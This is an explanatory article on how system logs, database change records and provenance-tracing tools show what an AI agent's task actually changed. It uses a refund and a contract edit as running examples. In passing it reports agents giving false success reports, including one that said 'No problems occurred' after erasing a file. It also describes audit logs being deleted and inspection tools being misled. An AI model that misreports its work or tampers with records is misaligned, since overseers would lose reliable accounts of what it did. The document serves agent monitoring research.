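# From raw change records to meaningful effects: describing what an AI agent's task changed

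## What does a system record show when an agent finishes a task?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send requests to outside services. The computers it uses keep change records, which are entries that the operating system, a file system or a database makes when something changes, such as when a file is written or a row is updated. The person who delegated the task wants to know the effect, meaning the change in terms they care about, such as "refund issued". The semantic gap is the difference between what the change records contain and what a reader needs to know about their meaning. Lifting is the work of turning change records into a description of effects.

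### A refund of $48.20

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle support requests. A customer's $120.00 order included a $48.20 kettle that arrived broken, and a manager tells the agent to refund only the kettle. The agent calls the shop's refund tool, which contacts the payment provider and updates the shop's database. The agent then replies that the job is done. The task leaves traces in several places.

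| Where | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Process 4127 opened a connection to an outside address, wrote 612 bytes and read 1,038; it then exchanged data with the database server |
| Connection to the payment provider | Time, address and volume of traffic; the contents are encrypted |
| Orders table | Order 7741: status changed from "paid" to "partially_refunded" |
| Refunds table | New row: order_id = 7741, amount_cents = 4820, state = pending |
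| Ledger table | Two new rows of 4820 cents each, a debit to "refunds" and a credit to "provider_balance" |

The manager wants something like this: "The shop has asked the payment provider to refund the customer $48.20 for the broken kettle. The customer does not have the money yet. The other $71.80 of the order is unchanged."

No row of the table records a $48.20 refund for a kettle. The operating system's entries lack the amount. The refund row has the amount, as a whole number of cents, but not the item. The kettle's name is in a list of order lines that the agent never changed, so it doesn't appear in any change record. The ledger lists the amount twice because bookkeepers enter every payment on two accounts, and a reader who didn't know this might add the entries and get $96.40. The order row is already marked "partially_refunded" while the refund row is still pending.

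*The Refund object*, a page in the documentation of Stripe, a large payment provider, lists a refund's possible statuses as pending, waiting for some action, succeeded, failed or canceled. A refund can be pending for different reasons, including ordinary processing and a lack of funds. Even after a refund has gone through, the bank returns the money if the customer has closed the account, which can take up to 30 days according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The entry that shows whether the customer got the money may therefore not exist yet when the agent finishes.

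### A clause gone from a contract

Suppose a small supplier asks an agent to shorten a services contract saved as a .docx file. Clause 11 caps the supplier's liability to its client at the past twelve months' fees. The agent assumes the clause is boilerplate and deletes it.

A .docx file is a compressed archive of XML files, which are text files with tags that mark their structure. Saving the document rebuilds the archive, so comparing the old and new files byte by byte shows little more than that some program rewrote the file. A font change could look much the same. A tool that unpacks the archive and compares the text finds that one paragraph is missing and that the old clauses 12 to 19 have new numbers.

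Eight of those nine differences are by-products of the ninth, the missing paragraph. The supplier needs to know that its liability under the contract is now uncapped, but the missing paragraph alone does not establish this. It also has to be true that no other clause contains a cap and that the governing law does not supply one, and neither fact appears in any comparison.

### How the records come about

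A program cannot open a file, start another program or use the network on its own. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each such request is a system call. On Linux, the Audit system compares system calls with rules that an administrator has set beforehand and sends the matches to a background program, which writes them to a log. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* gives the event that results when an ordinary user tries to read a protected configuration file. Three of its four records, abridged, look like this:

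```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1364481363.243:24287): arch=c000003e syscall=2 success=no exit=-13 ... pid=3538 auid=1000 ... comm="cat" exe="/bin/cat" ...
type=PATH msg=audit(1364481363.243:24287): ... name="/etc/ssh/sshd_config" ...
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1364481363.243:24287) : proctitle=636174002F6574632F7373682F737368645F636F6E666967
```

The shared number 24287 marks the lines as one event. System call 2 is "open", and exit code -13 means that the kernel refused permission. The long string at the end is the command line, `cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config`, written in hexadecimal so that users can't confuse the log's parser with their own text. The `auid` field holds the identity that somebody logged in with. Every later process inherits it, so an agent started from a person's own terminal appears in the log under that person's number.

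This kind of log reliably records who tried to open what, provided that a rule covered the call, but it records much less about content. *WATSON* (Zeng, Chua and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to recognise behaviour in such logs, includes the record of a single read, in which process 30204 took 25 bytes from file descriptor 3, the number by which the process refers to an open file. The log does not show what those bytes were. The logs are also large. In the study's example, installing one software package produced over 50,000 events, and a single desktop machine can easily produce over a million a day.

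Security analysts sort through these records with a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose edges are the recorded operations between them. Zeng and colleagues write each event as a triple, so copying a file becomes (cp, read, secret.txt) and (cp, write, Pro2.c). In their example, an employee copies a confidential document under a name that suggests program code, runs the compiler on it and uploads it to a repository he controls. The graph traces the document's path well, but honest programmers also routinely compile and upload files. Analysts faced this semantic gap long before agents arrived. In the refund case, the graph would connect the tool's process to the payment provider and the database, and it would look the same for a refund of $84.20.

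An eBPF probe, a small program that an administrator loads into a running kernel, can get closer to the content. The kernel checks the program for safety, then runs it whenever execution reaches a chosen point. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches some probes where processes start, files open and connections begin. It attaches others to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in common encryption libraries, to read outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. The probes slowed a coding agent by 2.9% on average across three programming workflows. AgentSight uses them to read the traffic between an agent and its language model. The same method could recover the amount in the refund request if the refund tool used a library that the probes cover. It would not show what the provider did with the request, apart from whatever the provider sent back.

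Zheng and colleagues use "semantic gap" slightly differently, to mean the distance between an agent's intent, as expressed in its prompts and replies, and its low-level actions. Linking the two helps catch an agent that attackers have hijacked. It would not tell the manager whether the provider accepted the refund, because an instruction to refund followed by a connection to the provider is consistent with either outcome.

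File systems and version control produce another kind of record by keeping earlier versions of files and comparing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reviews the main options. Git, the version control program most programmers use, tracks selected files inside one project directory. It misses everything outside that directory, as well as files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. ZFS and Btrfs, file systems that can preserve old versions of whole directory trees, cover more files but mix the agent's changes with those of every other program that wrote there. OverlayFS records all writes in a separate layer above an untouched original, but that layer holds only the accumulated result and doesn't separate one command's changes from the next's.

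YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk, keeps a journal of changes and by default marks the end of each command. One worked example shows how much the description of a change depends on the level at which it is recorded. A program empties file x, writes new contents into it, deletes file y, renames x to y, creates a directory c, and moves the directory that holds the files into c under a new name. These six system calls produce five journal entries, because writing to a file that YoloFS has already set aside adds none. The summary that the user reviews lists the directory as renamed, x as deleted and y as modified. Somebody watching the calls would have seen the program delete y and put x in its place, which is also correct.

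A comparison of files can leave out a lot. *Returning to Development States* (2026) froze a coding agent's machine partway through a task that involved a warehouse database, then let new agents take over. Agents that received only the saved Git changes finished in none of five attempts, while those that received a snapshot of the whole machine, including the database, finished in four of five. Snapshots this broad can be taken often. The system in *Planarian* (2026) takes one of the agent's sandbox after every tool call, which added about 1% to the running time on nine system-administration tasks.

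For the refund, the most informative record is the database's own. A database such as PostgreSQL keeps a log of the changes it makes, and a feature called logical decoding prints them in readable form. In the format of PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Examples*, the three new rows of the refund would come out roughly so:

```
BEGIN 88213
table public.refunds: INSERT: id[integer]:5512 order_id[integer]:7741 amount_cents[integer]:4820 state[text]:'pending'
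table public.ledger: INSERT: id[integer]:90341 account[text]:'refunds' side[text]:'debit' amount_cents[integer]:4820
table public.ledger: INSERT: id[integer]:90342 account[text]:'provider_balance' side[text]:'credit' amount_cents[integer]:4820
COMMIT 88213
```

This log does include names and values, and its BEGIN and COMMIT lines show that the rows took effect together. But when somebody creates a new table, PostgreSQL's example output contains only an empty transaction, a BEGIN followed by a COMMIT. The log also omits whatever happened outside the database, including the provider's answer, unless the shop's software stored it.

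A state diff does without a log. It is the set of insertions, deletions and updates between a snapshot taken before the task and one taken after it. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, who use state diffs to score agents, define it over database tables:

- added = T_after ∖ T_before
- deleted = T_before ∖ T_after
- modified = pairs (x, x′) with the same primary key and x ≠ x′

T is the set of rows, and the primary key is the column that identifies a row, such as the order number. Read literally, the first two lines would also catch the new and old versions of an updated row, but a program can use the key to pair them and count one update. The refund produces three insertions, one update and no deletions. A state diff doesn't show the order of events or anything that the agent changed and then changed back. It also doesn't identify who made a change. Pysklo and colleagues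 avoid this last problem by giving each run a private copy of the environment, so that every difference comes from the agent under test. In a working shop, though, other staff and programs write to the same tables in the same minute.

### Why anyone starts from records

All this is laborious to read, and the agent has already supplied a readable account. "I've refunded the kettle" is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did and achieved. But if the agent misunderstood the task or overlooked an error message, its self-report will repeat the mistake. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of mishaps, including one in which an agent declared "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that agents under pressure can fabricate reports of success. Even if self-reports are rarely wrong, records are still needed because the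 reader cannot tell from the wording which ones are.

The database writes the change records, not the agent. When the refund tool inserts a row, nothing in the agent's closing message can alter the resulting log entry. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a recorder for agent runs, applies the same principle to network traffic by capturing what the agent's software sent rather than what that software reported about itself.

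This independence is limited because the agent often chooses the values that the database stores, so a stored value can be the agent's own report. For example, Stripe's refund object has a field for the reason, and one permitted value is "requested_by_customer". If the agent filled it in, the record is good evidence that somebody entered that value but poor evidence that the customer asked for a refund.

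Records also need protection after they are written. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, therefore distinguishes how a record was produced from how well it resists later modification. A kernel log can be produced reliably and still be easy to alter. In one of Zhong and colleagues' demonstrations, a malicious script deletes the audit log, and Git stores its history in an ordinary directory that an agent can overwrite. Zeng and colleagues assume that the operating system and its logs are intact.

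NovaFabric digitally signs and timestamps its recordings, so later tampering can be detected. But a recording can still be incomplete, because by default the agent keeps running after an error inside NovaFabric, and part of the run may go unrecorded. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

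## Why does the record not settle what was done?

Suppose the logging had worked perfectly, so that no entry is missing and nobody has altered one since. A reader of the refund records would still have to bring something to them, such as the knowledge that bookkeepers enter each payment twice. Lifting is therefore a function of two things:

L(R, C) = E

The change records alone would determine the effect only if the same records had the same effect in every context where they could arise. Context here means everything else that bears on what the records mean. A single pair of cases with the same records but different effects is enough to show that the records alone don't determine the effect, and such pairs are easy to find.

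### Same records, different effects

Payment providers commonly give a shop a test account alongside its live one so that developers can try out their software. The test account accepts the same requests and sends back the same kind of reply, but no money moves. Suppose somebody left the test account's key in the settings of the shop's refund tool. The tool would insert the same refund row and the same two ledger rows, and make the same change to order 7741. The traffic could go to the same address and be the same size, and encryption would hide the key. But the customer can expect the $48.20 only if the tool used the live key.

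The same is true of the contract. If a schedule at the back repeats the cap, deleting clause 11 shortens the contract but leaves the cap in place. A comparison of the old and new files lists the same differences whether or not that schedule exists, because the agent never touched it.

Two different actions can leave the same record. WinSCP, a file-transfer program for Windows, reads a user's private key file when the user logs in to a server, and also when the user uploads that file. *SemFlow* (Kavousi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small company whose web team shares one key, which turns up in a public folder on the company's server. Investigators draw a provenance graph for each team member's machine. Every graph shows WinSCP reading the key file and writing to the server, so the people who only logged in look as guilty as whoever uploaded the key.

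A guess from the records can still be good. The best guess from R alone is the most probable effect, which is wrong with probability 1 − maxₑ P(e | R). If two in every hundred such refund rows came from the test account, "the shop has requested a refund" would be right 98 times out of 100, but reading the rows more carefully would not identify the other two.

### Where the term "semantic gap" comes from

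The term "semantic gap" entered computer security around 2001, with a proposal to move security services out of the operating system and into the layer beneath it. That layer is the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. An intruder who takes over the operating system inside the virtual machine can switch off its logs, but should not be able to reach the monitor. However, the monitor handles memory and disk transfers, not files and users, so a service that checks whether anyone has changed a file first needs information about how the operating system arranges files on the disk. The semantic gap is the difference between the data the monitor handles and the information the service needs.

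*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes a working detector built on this plan and names the approach virtual machine introspection. In one example, the detector checks for tampering with `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins. The monitor can supply any page of memory, but a component called the OS interface library has to work out which pages hold the code of `sshd` and which parts of that code are on disk. The library is built from prior knowledge of a particular operating system, so a different operating system needs a different library. It corresponds to C in the formula above. If an intruder rearranges the operating system so that the library no longer matches it, the detector can misread memory that it has copied perfectly.

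In *SoK*, their 2014 survey of this work, Jain, Baig and colleagues split the problem in two. They consider the weak semantic gap, the engineering task of building such tools, largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the same task when the operating system may itself be hostile, and they knew of no solution to it.

Researchers who work on logs adopted the term and applied it closer to the user. Viswanathan, Hussain and colleagues (2011), in *A semantic framework for data analysis in networked systems*, place the gap between raw data and "the user's high-level understanding of the system". Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020), in *OmegaLog*, use the term for the distance between layers of a system, since system-call logs lack information that applications have, such as email addresses and web server response codes. Zeng and colleagues apply the term closest to the user, placing the gap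 between logged events and behaviours, which they define by the user's intended goal.

Recovering a user's goal is much harder than recovering a list of running processes, because the machine doesn't store the goal. A tool that reconstructs the process list can be checked against the machine. The success of such introspection tools is therefore poor evidence that anyone can recover goals, or refunds, from records.

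### What is missing, and whether more logging would supply it

Six kinds of context are missing from the change records, and they differ a good deal in how far better logging would help.

**What the fields mean.** The number 4820 means $48.20 only if the column counts cents and the order was in dollars. If the shop later began selling in Japan and kept the column, the same number on a Japanese order could mean 4,820 yen, because shops don't price in fractions of a yen. Logging can supply all of this context if somebody writes down what each field means and stores the current definitions with the records. Keeping the definitions current is difficult, as Jain and colleagues found with the Linux kernel. A new version comes out every two or three months and may change how the kernel lays out its data, and experts could not update their handwritten tools fast enough.

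A change record does not show what the application will do next. A row marked "pending" may describe a request that the shop has already sent, or it may be an instruction for another program. Suppose a second shop's refund tool only inserts the row, and a scheduled job later contacts the provider but skips orders more than ninety days old. The row for an older order will stay pending forever, and no refund will follow. Similarly, a directory entry waiting for deletion in the kernel can contain pointers to memory that the kernel has already reused. The kernel no longer follows those pointers, so they do no harm, but an inspection tool that follows every pointer will read unrelated data. The application's code would help a reader work out what happens next, as would a log of the job's later runs if the reader can wait for them.

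The record does not settle what outside parties did. The shop can store the provider's reply, which is good evidence of what the provider reported but weaker evidence of what the customer's bank did afterwards. Similarly, deleting a paragraph from the draft contract does not expose the supplier to anything until the client agrees to that draft, perhaps by signing a printed copy. More detailed logs on the supplier's computer would not record the signature, so the supplier needs someone else's records or a scan of the signed page.

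What a recorded change means depends partly on which conventions apply. A row in a table named "refunds" is a pattern of stored bits, and it is connected to a refund only because people treat such rows in a certain way. The philosopher John Searle put the general rule as "X counts as Y in context C" and called the results institutional facts. His standard example is money, which is money because people accept it as such.

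*On Brute Facts* (Anscombe, 1958) had already taken up the same matter with an example about buying potatoes. Anscombe imagines telling her grocer that truth covers only relations between ideas and matters of fact, so it applies to the claim that he delivered the potatoes but not to the claim that she owes him for them. The grocer would be right to object. Given the ordinary practice of buying and selling, owing the money consists in having ordered the potatoes and received them. The debt isn't a further event that a more watchful observer would have noticed after the delivery.

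Anscombe describes the delivery as "brute relative to" the debt. Wiseman (2020) describes this as a relation between facts and descriptions of human affairs. The relation can hold at several levels. A man's carrying a sack to a door is brute relative to his having delivered potatoes, just as the new row is brute relative to the shop's having recorded a refund. The relation also depends on circumstances being normal. If the same potatoes arrived at the same door as part of a film scene, nobody would owe anything for them. Likewise, a new row in the test account does not amount to the shop's having recorded a refund.

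Logs can include some of this context. The shop can store its refund policy with the records, and the supplier can store the rules on how the parties may amend their contract. But a written rule covers only the cases its author thought of, so somebody still has to judge whether the case at hand is a normal one.

Whether the agent finished the task depends on what the user asked for. The same records show a finished task if the manager wrote "refund the kettle", but one that is $71.80 short if she wrote "refund the order". Logging the request is easy and works well here, since the agent's software can save every instruction it receives. The saved instructions are less helpful when the request was vague. "Shorten this contract" leaves unclear whether the agent may remove a liability cap, and the supplier who asked may not have thought about it. The only way to find out is to ask the supplier,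 who may not decide until then.

Whether a change counts as an achievement depends on what would have happened without the agent, which no log records. Suppose the shop runs a job every night that refunds any item a customer has reported as broken. The customer would then have had the refund by the next day anyway, and the agent only brought it forward by a few hours. An engineer can sometimes test this by restoring a snapshot from before the task and letting the night run without the agent. That would give good evidence about the shop's software but little about people, such as whether the customer would have lost patience and asked the bank to reverse the whole payment.

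### One action under several true descriptions

Even with all this context, there would be no single correct description of what was done. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (Davidson, 1963) gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did one thing, which can be described in four ways. The philosopher Hornsby also counts only one action, but would rather say that somebody who flips a switch and turns on a light has done two things, and that the person's doing one is the same as their doing the other.

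The agent that edited the contract deleted a paragraph. By doing so, it also shortened the document, removed the liability cap and will expose the supplier to unlimited claims if the client signs. Listing these as four separate changes would overstate how much the agent did. Reporting only the deletion would be accurate but nearly useless, because the supplier might well read "removed one paragraph, renumbered eight clauses" and approve the edit without realizing the liability cap is gone.

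Davidson's example also helps explain why the important description is easy to miss. He flipped the switch intentionally to turn on the light, but the same action alerted the prowler, which he did not intend. People usually describe what they did in terms of what they meant to do, and an agent's closing message is likely to follow the task in the same way. If the supplier asked for a shorter contract, the message reports a shorter contract. It leaves out the loss of the cap, which, like alerting the prowler, was not the purpose of the action. This problem arises for anyone who describes a change only in terms of the task, whether or not an AI agent has intentions in the full sense.

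Which description to give depends on what the reader needs it for. A lawyer needs to know about the cap. An assistant preparing the document for signature needs to know that eight clauses have new numbers, since cross-references elsewhere may now point to the wrong ones. Someone who has to fit the contract on four pages needs to know its length. All three descriptions are true, and the file comparison gives no basis for ranking them. The records still rule out some descriptions for every reader, such as "the agent moved clause 11 to the end" and "the agent refunded $84.20". Anyone who wants to grade the true descriptions has to decide first whom they are for.

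### Would richer logs close the gap?

An engineer could fairly object that the pairs of cases above depend on poor logging. Adding a column to the refunds table for the name of the account the tool used would distinguish the test refund from the real one.

Kavousi and colleagues took a similar approach to the shared-key example. Their system records each logged event's call stack, the chain of functions inside the program that led to the event. They run an application while it performs a known operation, such as an upload, and again while it does other things. The call stacks that occur only during the operation become its signature, and the system labels later events that match. Reading a key to log in and reading it to upload it involve different functions, so the two graphs now differ, and investigators can see that the upload came from Alice's computer. The extra load on processor and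 memory stayed below 4% in tests with 16 popular applications.

This success shows that records can capture some of what previously had to come from context. But somebody had to know beforehand that the difference between logging in and uploading was worth recording. The call stack would not distinguish an employee who stole the key from one whose manager had told her to copy it to the server, because both would run the same functions. It would probably not distinguish the test refund from the live one either, since the same code runs with a different key.

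The extreme case of this objection is a log that leaves out nothing that happened inside the machine, and the 2001 proposal included one. Such a log saves the machine's starting state, then records every input from outside and the exact moment it arrived, which is enough to replay the whole run, instruction by instruction. Garfinkel and Rosenblum mention a system called ReVirt that supports this sort of logging and replay. But the 2001 proposal raised the semantic gap partly in connection with replay. An analyst with a complete replay still has to know how the operating system stores its files before any of it becomes readable. Even a perfect replay of the shop's server would also leave out what happened at the bank, because it covers only the server.

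The engineer might then propose logging the context as well: the field definitions, the refund policy, the manager's instruction and whatever the provider is willing to share. This is sound advice, and much of the practical work of lifting consists of following it. But it gives up the original claim that the change records alone settle what was done. "Pending means that the provider has not confirmed the refund" is someone's statement about what change records mean, not a record of a change, and it can be mistaken or out of date.

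The interpretation of a record is also open to tampering. Jain and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder swaps two fields of a kernel data structure after an inspection tool has learned the layout. The tool then reads every byte correctly but mistakes each field for the other. An agent with permission to alter the shop's tables could cause the same kind of error by accident, for instance by changing a column from cents to dollars without updating its definition.

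## Which records belong to the same action?

In the same minute that the agent refunds the kettle, a customer pays for a toaster, a staff member corrects an address, and a second agent refunds a lamp. The shop's server writes all of these changes to the same logs and tables, so anyone describing the kettle refund must first pick out its records.

Grouping records by action takes two steps. Segmentation divides the stream of change records into units, each meant to hold the records of one action. Attribution means deciding which agent, request or step caused a recorded change, so that the $48.20 refund is matched to the manager's request about the kettle and not to somebody else's request about the lamp. Mistakes in either step carry through to the description. If the kettle's unit also contains the lamp's ledger rows, even an accurate summary of the unit will include a refund that the manager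 never requested. If the change to order 7741 ended up in another unit, the summary will omit it, and the remaining rows won't show that anything is missing.

### Dependency explosion

An operating system's log records what a process read and wrote, but not which reads affected which writes. To catch every real connection, an analyst has to assume that each write depends on everything the process had read by then. That does little harm with a program like `cp`, which copies a file and stops. But a server may run for months, and the same assumption can then link a single output to months of inputs. Security researchers call this dependency explosion.

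Suppose the refund tool is such a server and handles n requests one after another, each with one input and one output. Only n links between inputs and outputs are real. But the cautious assumption gives the first output one link, the second output two links and so on, for a total of

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

After 200 refunds the graph has 20,100 links, and 19,900 of them are false.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a real case in which a user kept a mail program and Firefox open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and read 14 emails. A link in one of the emails led to a malicious program, which Firefox saved to disk. The provenance graph contained 225 network connections, any of which could have been the file's source. Choosing by timestamp would have given the wrong answer, because the connection closest in time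 to the save was a harmless one to Google. Firefox queues each file write for another part of the program to carry out, and 21 unrelated connections were active while this one was in the queue.

According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), these graphs can still exceed a million edges, while technical managers in a survey wanted to see about 10 to 100.

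### Cutting a process into units

The classic answer is execution partitioning, which splits a long-running process into shorter stretches and treats each as a separate node in the graph. *ProTracer* (2016) states the resulting rule that an output depends only on earlier inputs in the same stretch. For the refund server, that would cut the 20,100 links back to 200.

BEEP, the system that Lee and colleagues built, divides a program's execution into units by looking for loops. A long-running program usually waits for something to happen, deals with it and goes back to waiting, so each pass through this loop makes a natural unit. Lee and colleagues looked at 94 long-running Linux programs, 51 of them servers, and found such a loop in every one.

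BEEP doesn't need the program's source code. Engineers run the program on sample tasks and record all its loops. They keep the loops that are at or near the top level and exchange data with the outside world. In Firefox, this left 9 of 25,564 loops. BEEP then modifies the program so that it logs the start and end of every pass through these loops.

One request can still spread over several units. In Apache, a widely used web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts it in a queue, and another takes it out and answers it. BEEP joins two units when both use the same memory, such as the queue entry. It can't do this for all shared memory, though, because every unit also writes to a common log buffer, and joining units on that basis would bring back the explosion. BEEP therefore ignores memory shared by several passes of the same loop.

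In the Firefox case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and kept the email responsible. It slowed the programs it modified by less than 1.4%. An older method, which cuts wherever a program reads from the network, reduced the graph to 145 edges but lost the path to the email. A smaller graph is easier to read, but its size doesn't show whether the cuts are in the right places.

Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017), in *MPI*, found two weaknesses in BEEP when they tried it on a similar case. The sample tasks had not included Firefox's "Go back" button, so the chain broke at a page where the user had pressed it. The units were also far too small. Scrolling a page or moving the mouse produced a separate unit, and downloading one file with a file-sharing program produced thousands.

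With MPI, the developer annotates the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab, and the tool then inserts the markers automatically. Most programs in the tests needed only two or three annotations, and in *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues (2022) aimed to automate that step too. Hassan and colleagues instead recovered the units from log messages that applications already write.

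With MPI, a developer can divide the same Firefox session by window, tab, website or page. These divisions overlap, since one tab can show several websites and one website can appear in several tabs. An agent's work can also be divided in several ways. If the manager asks for five refunds in one message, grouping the records by request gives one unit, and grouping them by order gives five. She needs the first grouping to check that the agent followed her instruction, and the bookkeeper needs the second to check the accounts. Neither grouping is wrong, though a segmentation method can still be wrong about which records belong to order 7741.

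Choosing where to collect the records also involves a trade-off between covering the whole machine and splitting processes into units. *History is a Vast Early Warning System* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the options and found none that does both. Recording inside the kernel or underneath the operating system can cover everything but doesn't split processes. Recording inside applications provides the units but misses whatever happens elsewhere. *HADES* (2024) instead divides the records by login session, which also works across several machines. For an agent this would often be too coarse, because one session can include dozens of requests.

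### WATSON: grouping by similarity

WATSON (Zeng et al., 2021) cuts a log into units and also tries to recognise when two units are instances of the same behaviour. It is meant for a security analyst who has a log but no statement of what anyone was trying to do. Its method has five steps.

It first writes each log entry as a triple of subject, operation and object.

Next it learns an embedding for every program, file, connection and operation. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 64 of them, arranged so that items with similar uses get similar numbers. The training method, called TransE, adjusts the numbers until

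h + r ≈ t

holds for the triples in the log, where h, r and t are the embeddings of the three parts in order, and fails for triples with a randomly substituted part. If the C compiler reads both a.c and b.c, both files have to lie near "compiler + read", so they also end up near each other. Names play no part in this. WATSON starts from arbitrary identifiers, and a temporary file called `ccw4T8Hh.s` can still turn out to resemble one called `cc0JjLYr.s`.

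The third step divides the records into units. WATSON starts from a file or a connection and follows the data forward in time through every process and file it reaches. For context, it also goes one step back from each of these. It stops at items that would link unrelated activity, such as `firefox` or the file that stores a user's past commands. People have to choose these stopping points, so Zeng and colleagues claim only to have reduced dependency explosion.

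WATSON then removes routine entries and gives each remaining event a weight of

w(e) = log(S / Sₑ)

where S is the number of login sessions and Sₑ the number of sessions that contain the event. An event that occurs in every session gets log 1 = 0 and drops out. The weighted events add up to one list of numbers for the whole unit. The reduction can be drastic. Of the more than 50,000 entries from installing one package, 1,243 were left after the clean-up and 480 made it into the final pattern.

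Finally, WATSON compares the units and merges those that are similar enough, using a threshold of 0.85 on a scale where identical directions score 1. It shows the most typical member of each group to an analyst, who names the group. Once the analyst has labeled a group "program compilation", for example, WATSON can attach that label to later units that match, but it does not create labels itself.

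For the test, four users repeated 17 distinct everyday routines, such as compiling programs and installing packages, and two engineers carried out eight simulated attacks. Together with two weeks of ordinary background activity, this produced 5,280 sessions. For each of these 25 behaviours, Zeng and colleagues took the pattern from one session and searched for it in the others. On average, WATSON found 94.2% of the sessions that contained the behaviour (recall), and 92.8% of the sessions it picked were correct (precision). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 92.8%. In the attack sessions, WATSON reduced the number of events an analyst would have to read by a factor of about 134.

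WATSON groups things by how they are used, which often matches what they mean but doesn't have to. Its precision fell to about 50% for two routines that differed only in whether the user had edited a program with `vim` or the closely related `vi` before uploading it. Zeng and colleagues call this confusion reasonable, and it is if the goal is to describe effects, since both users uploaded a program. But the embeddings also put a private key next to its public key because the same login program reads both files, even though publishing the private key gives access away and publishing the public key is harmless.

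The figures come from people who repeated set tasks with the same commands. An agent may solve the same task differently each time, so the pattern from one run would probably match the next less well.

Later systems, built for agents, start instead from the agent's instructions, which are sent as text from the agent's machine to the language model and can be captured on the way. They then connect these known requests with recorded changes, so they have less need to guess at behaviours from the log alone.

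### AgentSight: linking by circumstance

AgentSight reads the traffic between an agent and its language model, and it uses three clues to connect a reply from the model with the system events that follow. First, it tracks which process started which, so a command that the agent's shell started counts as the agent's. Second, it links events that occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. Third, it searches the events for text from the reply, such as a file name or a web address.

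Zheng and colleagues report that this merging reduced 521 events to 37 in one security test. With a team of six coding agents, 3,153 events still remained after merging, so the result isn't always short enough to read. AgentSight passes the merged events to a describing model, a language model that turns change records into prose and is separate from the acting agent. How much readers can rely on that prose is a separate question.

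Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together establish cause definitively, but they give no figures for how often the links are correct. The refund example suggests how each clue could fail. The shop's refund server was running before the agent started, so it falls outside the agent's family tree. If two agents issue refunds within half a second, timing can't separate them, and the Firefox case shows that a busy program can delay a write until after unrelated events. Matching text works well for something like order number 7741, but badly for a file called `report.csv` that three different requests have written to.

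### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the agent

Neither ancestry nor timing can link a change to the agent's action when the work happens later. Suppose the manager asks the agent for a stock report every night. The agent writes a short script and adds a line to the crontab, a file that lists jobs for `cron`, a standard scheduling program. At two in the morning, hours after the agent has exited, `cron` starts the script, which writes the report. `cron` is not a child process of the agent, so the script does not descend from the agent either.

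Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, attach the link to the things the agent touches. When their probes detect a new prompt on its way to the language model, they give it a number, and the thread that sent it carries this number as a label. The label spreads by a few fixed rules:

- A new process inherits the label of its parent.
- A file takes the label of a labelled process that writes to it.
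- A process takes the label of a file that it opens or executes.
- A network connection passes the label from the sending process to the receiving one.

If the request for the stock report is number 31, the script and the crontab both carry the label 31 when the agent exits. The label passes to `cron` when it reads them, then to the process it starts, and finally to the report file. Anyone can later trace the report to the manager's request.

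Bao and colleagues tested this sequence with a scheduled job from a simulated attack, and AgentLoupe connected the delayed run to the original request. In a second test, one session wrote an instruction into a file that a later session read and acted on, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both connections. Their argument follows from how AgentSight works, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

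They did compare the running time of the two tools, over five runs of each task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | +4.5% | +4.5% |
| Writing and checking a program | +2.5% | +8.0% |
| Compiling a program | +1.7% | +7.7% |

Most of the slowdown comes from spreading the labels. With that part turned off, compilation was 0.1% faster than without the tool, so differences of a fraction of a percent are probably noise.

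Labels that spread by contact can also cause a dependency explosion. Suppose an employee opens the agent's script in a text editor to read it. Under the rules above, the editor gets label 31, and so does a letter to a supplier that she saves from the same editor ten minutes later. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number, notes any earlier label, and prevents older labels from replacing newer ones. Users can also exclude certain files or let labels expire, but if labels expire after a day, AgentLoupe will lose track of a job that runs once a week.

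Nobody knows yet how well these protections work. Bao and colleagues say they have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a real one. They also have not measured the accuracy of the language model that analyses the result, although it gave its findings in the two cases confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. The tests show that a label can be carried from a request through to its delayed effect, but not that a label found on a file is usually right.

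Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a simpler tool on the same idea, with a mark that is either present or absent. They write the state of all processes and files as a row of zeros and ones, τ, and each event as a matrix C that has a single 1 where the event connects one item to another. The update is

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus, and ∨ means "or". In words, an item has a mark afterwards if it had one before or if the event connects it to an item with a mark. Nothing in the formula ever removes a mark. And because the mark is a single bit, it can show that a file has some connection to the agent but not which of the agent's requests was behind it.

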